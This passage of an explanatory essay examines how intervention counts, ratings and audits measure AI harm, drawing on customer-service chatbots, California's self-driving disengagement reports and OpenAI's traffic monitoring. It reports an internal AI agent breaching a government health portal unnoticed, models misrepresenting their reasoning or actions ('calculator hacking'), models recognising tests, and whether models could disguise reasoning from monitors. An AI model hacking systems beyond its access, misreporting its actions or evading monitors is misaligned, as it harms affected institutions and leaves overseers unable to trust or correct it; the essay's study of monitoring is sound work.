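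The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and presumably nobody was approving each of its actions. The case therefore doesn't show that an attentive supervisor would have missed the breach. Nobody who could have stopped the agent noticed what it was doing at the time, so the detection rate was zero.

The portal's owners didn't notice the access either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also criticised OpenAI for waiting until 10 September to notify the government. The company sent its notice to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later.

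## Intervention counts compared with outcomes in customer service and driving

Customer support departments record how often a chatbot passes a customer to staff, and companies testing self-driving cars record how often the person behind the wheel takes over. Both practices began years before coding agents existed. Both fields also have separate evidence of outcomes, such as customers getting in touch again about an unsolved problem, or cars crashing.

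Self-driving cars are relevant here because California made companies report a count of interventions for more than a decade, then abandoned it as a measure of safety, though their record can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot trained with RLHF errs.

### Containment and resolution

In customer service, the containment rate is the share of conversations in which no member of staff took part. The resolution rate is the share in which the customer's problem was solved. Containment includes people who gave up:

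$$\text{containment} = \text{solved without staff} + \text{abandoned without staff}$$

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a chatbot. It helps 500 of them, 250 ask for a person, who helps them, and 250 give up. The company then hides the button for reaching a person, and 100 of the customers who would have used it give up instead.

| | Button easy to find | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 500 | 500 |
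| Staff solve the problem | 250 | 150 |
| Customer gives up | 250 | 350 |
| Containment rate | 75% | 85% |
| Customers whose problem was solved | 75% | 65% |

Containment rises by 10 points because 100 more people went without help.

### How one vendor counts a resolution

Intercom bills businesses for each conversation that its support chatbot, Fin, resolves. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* requires the AI agent to complete the request without human intervention and confirm the result with the customer. But Intercom also bills for "assumed" resolutions, which need no confirmation.

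*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post on Intercom's community forum, describes the poster's understanding of how Intercom bills for Fin. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or stops responding without asking for a human. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later reopens the same conversation. The poster asks what happens when the customer uses another channel instead, such as the phone. A contributor to *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, another discussion on the forum, says Intercom's published rule requires 24 hours of silence after Fin's last reply.

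Intercom therefore treats a user's silence as satisfaction and bills for it. The count of assumed resolutions can also include conversations in which a human stepped in. bosbeest, the Intercom customer who started that discussion, wrote in February 2025 that staff sometimes saw Fin give a wrong answer and replied themselves before the user could ask for a human. According to the post, Intercom still billed these conversations as assumed resolutions. If so, the chatbot got credit for conversations in which staff had noticed and corrected its error.

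Other businesses have complained about the gap between confirmed and assumed resolutions. In *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), one reported that many of the conversations counted as assumed resolutions had not been resolved, mostly when the question was complex or personal. These accounts come from businesses with complaints, some of them about money, so they show how the rule can fail but not how often it does.

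*Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026) is a request for Intercom to measure how many customers get in touch again after an assumed resolution. Intercom has marked it as released. The post notes that confirmed resolutions are also inconclusive, because a customer may find out later that the answer didn't work. A recontact rate would catch some of these cases, but it can't count customers who never return.

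Vendors also change what they count. Intercom has reported that Fin's average resolution rate was rising by 1% a month, but says that success "stopped being binary" as Fin took on harder work. It widened its definition of success to include cases where Fin works alongside a human agent. This is sensible for tasks such as a refund that needs a manager's signature. But a business that compares success rates from before and after such a change could mistake the effect of the new definition for an improvement in the chatbot.

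### When AI helps the support staff

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gave its human support agents an AI tool. The tool suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The study had data on 5,172 agents. Because the company introduced the tool gradually, the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet.

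With the tool, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers also wrote in a more positive tone and asked for a manager about a quarter less often.

A request for a manager is an intervention that the customer starts. The fall in these requests is more informative than a rise in containment would be, because every customer was already talking to a person and the researchers had other measures of how the conversations went. One of those measures, customers' survey scores, showed no clear change, so the fall doesn't establish that customers were more satisfied overall. Quality also dropped slightly among the best agents, which the average doesn't show.

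In the study, a person read every suggestion before a customer saw it and could discard the bad ones. The study therefore didn't test replacing staff with chatbots, though people sometimes cite it in support of that.

### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used a chatbot in place of staff. In February 2024 it announced that the chatbot, built with OpenAI, had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, which it called the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

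The comparison with 700 agents measures how much work staff no longer did. The fall in repeat enquiries is better evidence of solved problems, though the company reported the figure itself and it covered a single month. Customers whose enquiries are simple enough for a chatbot may also be easier to satisfy, so equal satisfaction doesn't mean the chatbot would do as well on the cases that staff still handled.

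In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company's approach had lowered quality. According to Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report on the interview, he said that quality suffers when cost becomes the main criterion. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person, and Klarna had begun a pilot in which support agents worked remotely and logged in when needed.

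The pilot had only two agents then, and Klarna was still expanding its use of AI, so the company was correcting its approach rather than retreating from AI. Siemiatkowski's remarks also don't prove that the 2024 figures were false. Service may have been good in the first month and deteriorated later, or the satisfaction scores may not have reflected problems that existed from the start.

By February 2026 he was again talking mainly about needing fewer people. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Klarna's workforce had fallen from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000, and that he expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030. He singled out jobs dealing with retailers and business partners as needing a human connection. Klarna could shrink its workforce whether or not its chatbot solves customers' problems, so these plans don't show whether the quality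 of service recovered.

### What California counted as a disengagement

Companies testing self-driving cars on California's roads had to report disengagements, which broadly means occasions when the self-driving system stopped driving or a person took over. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* gave the legal definition. A disengagement was a deactivation of autonomous mode in one of these situations:

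- Someone or something detected a failure of the technology.
- Safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control.
- In a car without a driver, the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required deactivation.

Each annual report also listed the miles driven in autonomous mode, the type of road, the cause of each disengagement and who or what started it.

The definition left companies to decide when safety had "required" a takeover. If a test driver sees a cyclist wobble and takes over at once, the company can only estimate what the car would have done, by simulating the next few seconds. If the simulated car avoids the cyclist, one company might conclude that safety hadn't required the takeover and not report it, while a more cautious company might still report it.

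California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which ran the system, tried to close this gap. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed requiring companies to report disengagements even if a simulation later suggested that nothing would have happened. The DMV has described the old rule inconsistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the definition in the regulations is narrower.

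The table shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors in a million miles, and its test drivers catch them all and take control another 1,000 times as a precaution.

| | Dangerous errors | Precautionary takeovers reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1,000 | 909 |
| Car makes half as many dangerous errors | 50 | 1,000 | 952 |
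| Drivers take half as many precautions | 100 | 500 | 1,667 |
| Company leaves out unnecessary takeovers | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |

Halving the number of dangerous errors improves the reported intervention figure by 5%, while changing only what the company reports makes it 11 times better with the same car and drivers. As with coding agents, the intervention rate depends on both the system's errors and the supervisor's decisions, but in driving the company also decides which interventions to publish.

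### Why companies' rates aren't comparable

Even a strict common definition of disengagement wouldn't make the rates comparable, because companies test in different places for different reasons. One company might drive the same quiet suburb for months, while another sends its cars into city traffic at night to find situations they can't handle. The second company should expect more disengagements and may learn more from them, but its rate would fall if it stopped testing in difficult places.

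The number of test miles also changes from year to year. *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (California DMV, 2025) reports that companies drove 4,498,066 test miles in the year to November 2024, about half as many as the year before. The next year's total was more than 9 million (California DMV, 2026). The totals change partly because the reports cover testing but not commercial service, so a company's miles can disappear from them when it starts carrying paying passengers.

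About 553,000 of the miles in the year to November 2024 were driven without a safety driver. Nobody in those cars could take the wheel, so including these miles in the takeover rate would lower it by 12%.

The companies that did best on these figures were among the critics. Claims Journal (2020) named Waymo, Cruise and Zoox as the leaders in miles driven and miles per disengagement, and reported that testing companies questioned the value of the data. It also called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. People therefore kept using them to compare companies. Regulators say the reports aren't meant for ranking companies, according to RV Travel's *Self-driving vehicles log 9 million miles in a year on California roads*.

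A change within one company is easier to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the DMV's data to show that miles per disengagement at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements over the 157,561 miles it drove in 2025. It reported 244, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

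Consumer Watchdog saw the change in Nuro's intervention rate as a bad sign for a planned robotaxi involving Uber and Lucid. It could be, but the rate would have changed in the same way if Nuro had moved to harder roads, fitted its system to a new vehicle or told its drivers to take over sooner. The company's descriptions of the 244 events may explain the change.

### Disengagements beside crashes

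Crashes measure safety more directly than disengagements do, but small test fleets have too few of them. If human drivers had one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles and Nuro's cars were exactly as dangerous, the cars would have had an average of 0.03 such crashes in their 157,561 test miles. A year without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers. Engineers do have plenty to study in the 244 disengagements.

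Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. In 2025, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a study of 56.7 million miles that the cars had driven without anyone behind the wheel. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

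Waymo's researchers made the comparison, the benchmark for human drivers depends on estimates of unreported crashes, and serious crashes were too rare to measure the reduction precisely. But the result is far more relevant to safety than miles per disengagement, because it counts injuries whether or not anybody intervened.

Waymo's crash figures don't validate the disengagement rate as a proxy for safety, because the two sets of figures describe different driving. Disengagements mostly come from test cars with a safety driver, who may prevent a crash by taking over, while Waymo's crash figures come from cars with nobody at the wheel. To find out whether disengagements predict crashes, researchers would need both figures for the same software on similar roads, from several companies that counted disengagements in the same way.

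Cruise's history is a reason not to assume that a low takeover rate means a car is safe. Claims Journal named Cruise among the leaders in 2020. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. A single crash can't establish that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than others. But the car made its worst error after the collision, in a situation so unusual that years of takeover records from ordinary traffic might never have revealed the problem.

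### Help from a remote assistant

A driverless car can also get human help without disengaging. Suppose it stops behind a lorry blocking the lane. The car contacts a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and confirms that it may cross the centre line to pass. The assistant doesn't steer or brake, so the self-driving system remains in control. A remote driver, by contrast, takes over the driving.

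A company could remove its safety drivers, hire remote assistants and report fewer disengagements, even if its cars needed human judgment as often as before. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time in complex city traffic. California's disengagement rules didn't require companies to report that figure.

Remote help is not in itself a sign of danger. A car that stops and requests help with a blocked lane may be safer than one that guesses, just as a coding agent may be right to ask before deleting a table. But a remote assistant can misjudge the scene or respond too late, and a car waiting for an answer can obstruct other people.

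The California DMV had been hearing about stopped cars since driverless vehicles became more common in 2021 and 2022. In 2025 it explained that remote assistants resolve many of these stops, but that the company sometimes has to send someone to retrieve the car. Companies didn't have to report such events under the old rules. A car could block a road while its self-driving system remained engaged, so the intervention count didn't include that harm.

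### What replaced disengagement reports

The DMV at first tried to improve disengagement reports. Its April 2025 proposal kept them but standardised their categories and made them monthly. The department argued that it could use the reports to learn which situations are difficult for a car and to discuss improvements with the manufacturer.

Companies objected that test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons, and that disengagements had the least direct connection with safety of the measures under discussion. The California DMV accepted this and adopted rules without disengagement reports on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The table of takeovers shows that the companies' argument is sound, even though they had an interest in dropping a figure that could embarrass them.

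Companies now have to report several kinds of event, along with their test miles:

| What companies report | When it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably | Errors that the driver doesn't notice or the company doesn't class as a failure |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car gets stuck and a person has to drive it, on board or remotely | Stops that a remote assistant resolves with advice |
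| Hard braking | The car brakes sharply in autonomous mode on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour | Dangerous driving without sharp braking, and any braking on slower streets |
| Collisions | The crash meets the federal reporting criteria | Near misses |

The first still counts interventions, though more narrowly. If a fault-free car starts to turn in front of a cyclist and the driver stops it, the company has to judge whether the car's bad decision counts as a "malfunction". The company therefore has to decide why the takeover was necessary, whereas the most troublesome question under the old rule was whether it was necessary at all.

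Hard braking differs from disengagements because the car's sensors can record it whether or not anyone is paying attention. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The DMV based its original threshold partly on research that linked hard braking to risky human drivers. That is better evidence than there has been for disengagements, but the link may be different for software, which can brake hard because it has correctly detected a child running into the road.

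The DMV limited the reports to faster roads after companies warned that the reports would otherwise fill up with harmless manoeuvres. Unexpected braking is more likely to cause collisions on those roads, as the department argues. But the limit excludes many residential streets and school zones, where a hard stop is more likely to involve a pedestrian.

### Counts within a single operator

Nuro's figures and the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that intervention counts are useful for comparisons within one company. The customer-support study is more convincing because it had a comparison group and other measures of the same conversations, whereas Nuro's routes, vehicles and instructions to drivers may all have changed.

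A support department can create similar conditions by assigning customers at random to two chatbots, keeping the button for reaching a person in the same place in both, and checking whether each customer makes contact again by any channel about the same problem within a week.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 70% | 75% |
| Contained customers who get in touch again | 10% | 25% |
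| Customers contained who don't return | 63% | 56% |

B has the higher containment rate, but A probably solves more problems. That conclusion could be wrong if A's customers were more likely to give up, so the department would have to ask some of the people who didn't return whether they had given up.

A car company could similarly run old and new software on the same routes without telling its test drivers which version they had. A rise in takeovers with the new version would then be good evidence that the drivers thought it behaved worse. This comparison stops working once the company removes the drivers, because takeovers from the driver's seat fall to zero however well or badly the car drives.

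## How the measures can be checked against harm

An operator has to measure harm separately to find out whether ratings or intervention counts track it. The basic tool is an audit sample, in which the operator picks cases by a known random rule and someone other than the user judges them for harm or error. Users who never leave a rating are as likely to be included as those who do. Auditors can also recognise harm that the user had no reason to report. A reviewer who knows housing law could see that the landlord's questions screened out families, even if the landlord was pleased with the questions.

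### Estimating harm from two samples

A small random sample may contain no serious harm at all, so it helps to run a classifier over all the conversations first. Suppose an assistant has one million conversations and the classifier flags 20,000 of them. Reviewers read 500 random flagged conversations and find harm in 50. They also read 2,000 random unflagged ones and find harm in 2. Scaling up each sample gives

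$$20{,}000 \times \frac{50}{500} + 980{,}000 \times \frac{2}{2{,}000} = 2{,}000 + 980 = 2{,}980$$

harmful conversations, or about 0.3%. A company that reviewed only flagged conversations would miss about a third of this estimated harm.

The estimate of harmful conversations among the unflagged ones is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 120 to 3,500, compared with about 1,500 to 2,600 for the flagged conversations. Finding one more harmful case among the unflagged conversations would have raised the estimate by 490.

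Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on unflagged conversations, even though they will find almost no harm there. With 2,500 reviews, the split in this example gives close to the most precise estimate possible. Without the classifier, reviewers would need to read about 5,400 randomly chosen conversations to match that precision.

### When an audit finds nothing

If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers find no harm in 3,000 random conversations, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An assistant with a million conversations a day could still have nearly 1,000 harmful ones. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations and find no harm, which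 would take about 5,000 hours at a minute each.

The rule holds only if reviewers recognise all the harm they read. If they recognise only half of it, the limit doubles to about 2 in 1,000. The limit also applies only to the kind of use in the sample. OpenAI added a similar caution to the GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026, saying that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

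### Comparing the proxies with audited harm

Once auditors have judged a sample, the operator can compare user ratings of the harmful and harmless conversations. But if users rate 1% of conversations, the 52 harmful ones in the example would probably have at most one rating in total, so the operator would need to audit a separate random sample of rated conversations. *Who's in Charge?* avoided this problem by starting with conversations that users had rated.

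Interventions are easier to compare because every session has a count, even if it is zero. If users stepped in during 30% of harmful sessions and 28% of harmless ones, the count would barely help to tell the two apart. The auditors should also note whether the user stepped in before or after the damage, because only an earlier intervention could have prevented it.

A proxy that differs clearly between harmful and harmless cases is useful for finding problems, but it may not reliably rank two versions of a system by safety. To test that, the operator has to check whether past changes in the proxy matched past changes in audited harm, which takes many releases. If a company had audited both versions in ten A/B tests and found a correlation of 0.6 between changes in the proxy and changes in harm, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9.

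Comparing each release with the previous one is more likely to mislead than running an A/B test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. The rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but an analyst making a simple before-and-after comparison could easily mistake it for the effect of a new model.

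### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a drug on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for an outcome such as death. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients whose irregular beats had responded to treatment to a drug or a placebo. Although the drugs improved the surrogate by suppressing irregular beats, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

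In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out a criterion for when a surrogate can replace the outcome in a trial. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect on it. For ratings and harm, the second condition is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{rating, version}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{rating})$$

This means that if someone knows how a user rated a conversation, learning which version the user had shouldn't change the estimated chance of harm. Suppose auditors examine 100,000 rated conversations with each version:

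| | Old version | New version, criterion met | New version, criterion not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 70,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Harm per 1,000 thumbs-up | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Thumbs-down | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Harm per 1,000 thumbs-down | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful conversations | 190 | 160 | 320 |

Ratings improve by the same amount in both cases, but harm rises by more than two thirds in the last column. Even in that column, conversations with a thumbs-down are more likely to be harmful than those with a thumbs-up, so an audit of that version alone would suggest that ratings were a reasonable guide to safety.

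Few surrogates in medicine meet Prentice's criterion fully, and a surrogate that meets it for one drug may not do so for another. Statisticians later developed less demanding methods, which test whether treatments that improved the surrogate more in past trials also improved the outcome more. The comparison of past A/B tests above works the same way. In both fields, the results are less reliable for a treatment that works in a new way, such as a model that a company has just begun training on its users' ratings.

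AI operators also have more difficulty establishing harm than drug researchers, who can usually find out whether a patient died. Auditors of AI systems often have to judge from a transcript whether someone was likely to come to harm.

### Asking a random sample, and asking again later

An operator can reduce selection bias by asking randomly chosen users for a rating. Suppose it asks 10,000 users and 4,000 answer, of whom 80% are satisfied. Satisfaction among all 10,000 is then between 32% and 92%, depending on what the others think. If 9,000 answer, with the same 80% satisfied, the range narrows to between 72% and 82%. The operator therefore gains more by getting replies from users it has already surveyed than by surveying more users.

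Pop-up surveys may get few replies. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), one expert warned that users tend to ignore such surveys unless they are unhappy. Even a modest survey with persistent follow-up would help with the statistical correction that Morandi and Viswanathan tried, because researchers could measure who leaves ratings instead of guessing. But the survey would still measure only satisfaction.

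Surveying users again after a few weeks can catch harm that they discover later. A tenant who was wrongly told that the landlord must return the deposit might give the answer a thumbs-up that day but rate it very differently a month later. It is better to ask about events, such as whether the landlord returned the money, than to request another rating, because the responses depend less on how the user feels about the assistant.

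The landlord's behaviour also affects the outcome, so a single bad outcome doesn't show that the advice was wrong. In an A/B test, such influences balance out on average between the two versions. If 86% of users approve of a new version at first and 70% do a month later, while approval of the old version stays near 80%, the new version's early lead was probably misleading. The company would have to wait a month to learn this, so it would need to delay the release or keep some users on the old version until then.

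Delayed ratings have their own selection bias, since users who had a bad experience may have left the product. They also miss harm that users never discover and harm to people other than the user.

### Planted errors and recorded reasons

An operator can estimate the detection rate, the share of an agent's errors that its supervisor catches, by planting known errors and counting how many the supervisor stops. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command used the same method on paid testers.

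Planted errors are more useful if the operator also records why people intervene, because the operator can then estimate how many real errors were missed, which the number of interventions alone doesn't show. Suppose supervisors step in 57 times in 1,000 turns, 30 of those times in response to an error. They also catch 60 of 200 planted errors, or 30%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the agent made about 30 / 0.30 = 100 errors, and supervisors missed about 70 of them. Allowing for chance in the planted-error test, they missed between about 50 and 95.

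Recording the reason for each intervention keeps changes of mind and precautionary stops from being counted as errors. But the reasons depend on the supervisor's judgment, and errors that nobody notices are still missed. Asking for a reason every time would annoy users, so an operator might ask about a random sample of interventions or, as Anthropic did, have a model classify them.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and designers can plant only the kinds they think of. If planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the operator will overestimate the detection rate. People may pay more attention if they know about the test or if it makes them encounter errors more often. The operator also has to make sure that a missed error does no damage, for example by showing a dangerous command that can't run.

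### Tests that can block a release

Before an A/B test, a company can set a maximum rate for some harmful behaviour and decide not to release any candidate that exceeds it, whatever users think of it. OpenAI promised something similar after the GPT-4o episode.

The rule has to specify what happens when there is too little evidence to decide. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 conversations, and a candidate has none in a test of 1,000. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. A company that blocks only candidates shown to exceed the limit would release it, while one that requires proof that a candidate is within the limit would test at least 2,000 more conversations. The second policy is safer and removes the incentive to run small tests that are unlikely to find failures.

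OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a less strict use of such estimates. Before release, OpenAI estimated how often the model would break its content rules in ordinary use. For harassment, the estimate was about 47 responses in 100,000, before counting the product's other safeguards. OpenAI said it would investigate further if the most safety-relevant categories got substantially worse, but didn't give a rate at which it would cancel the release.

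Blocking tests cover only behaviours that someone has thought to test, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It classified 99% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of conversations from real ChatGPT use. This is a good reason to compare test results with audits of real use, although it doesn't show that the model behaved better in the tests.

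### What OpenAI measured in ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has published several measurements of misbehaviour that don't depend on users noticing it. For the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, it used an automated monitor to read the reasoning that its models write before they answer. The monitor looked for deception, meaning answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. In conversations representative of real use, it flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning model. Some cases were minor, such as omitting sources the model was instructed to cite. But a user who is told that a model checked a website often can't tell whether it did, so user ratings would be a poor way to detect this kind of deception.

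OpenAI also had a model with web access check facts in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, main model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

By this measure, GPT-5's main model gave 44% fewer answers with a major error than GPT-4o, the model whose removal caused many complaints. A company that judged the change by those complaints could have concluded that accuracy had fallen. The main model's answers also contained fewer correct claims, which fits users' complaints that its answers were short.

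Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict a new model's misbehaviour before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next answer. A grading model labelled these answers. After release, the same grader labelled the new model's answers to real users, so the researchers could check their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

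When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For types of prohibited content, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed.

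The study's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers also found that an audit of simulated answers would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

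The method can easily miss very rare harm. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. The two-stage audit uses the same principle.

User reactions can also help researchers decide where to look for failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find and diagnose unknown failures from how users respond. This makes better use of complaints than counting them, but it still depends on users reacting to the failure.

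### When the grader is wrong

Most of these measurements rely on an AI grader, whose mistakes can matter as much as the sampling. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI traced a poor result on a hateful-content test to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. The fact-checking model used for GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the model tended to identify errors better than the reviewers did. This supports using the grader, but also means human judgments aren't a perfect standard.

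If an operator knows a grader's error rates, it can correct the result:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{share of real cases caught} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Using a separate set of conversations, OpenAI estimated that its deception monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses and that 81% of its flags were correct. The second figure depends on how common deception is. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, the true deception rates would be about 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5's reasoning model, a larger improvement than the raw flag rates suggest. About 80% of the flags for o3 would be correct, but only about half of those for GPT-5, because deception would be rarer.

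The real improvement would be smaller than the measured one if the newer model's deception were harder to detect. If the monitor caught only half of GPT-5's deception, the true rate would be about 2.2%. An operator therefore needs to recheck the grader for each new model by having people judge random samples of flagged and unflagged responses.

Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, so their predictions don't provide this check. The grader could have missed the same misbehaviour both times, and the predictions would still have looked accurate. To detect deception, graders also depend on a model's written reasoning being honest and readable. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.4 could rarely control the form of its reasoning on request, which is some evidence that it would struggle to disguise that reasoning. OpenAI warns that later models may be better at this.

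### Privacy and cost

Auditors have to examine conversations that users may have expected to stay private. *Who's in Charge?* used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which AI models classify conversations and summarise groups of similar ones, so researchers can study patterns without reading individual chats. Privacy limits restricted the analysis to single transcripts, which seldom showed what happened to the user afterwards.

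OpenAI removed identifying information automatically and included only conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These protections are sensible, but harm may be more common in the conversations they exclude. Someone who wants to discuss a crisis or an illness might choose a temporary chat, for example. An operator could ask some of these users for permission to review a conversation, though the people who agree may not be typical either.

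The time an audit takes depends on how rare the harm is and how long each case takes to judge. The 2,500 reviews in the first example would take about 42 hours at a minute each, which most companies that run large assistants could staff. Judging whether an agent left a security hole in a large program could take an expert hours. AI graders can cover far more cases, and people can then check a small random share of the verdicts. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

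Outsiders can do some of this work without a company's private data. Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions may be less accurate for other companies' products, because WildChat contains only conversations with ChatGPT models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents such data as a way for governments and independent researchers to evaluate models under realistic conditions.

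### Official guidance and duties

The NIST report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and it mainly records unsolved problems. Experts told NIST that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring AI systems after release and reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. They also raised Goodhart's law and the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get. Thumbs ratings and intervention counts are easy to get. The report imposes no duties on companies and doesn't recommend a particular audit method.

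The European Union's AI Act requires providers to monitor AI systems after release, but only those it classes as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because many people use it. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must have a monitoring plan, and must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

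The Act's main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 72 doesn't require random audits, so how much a monitoring plan reveals about harm will depend on what data the provider chooses to collect and what regulators accept.
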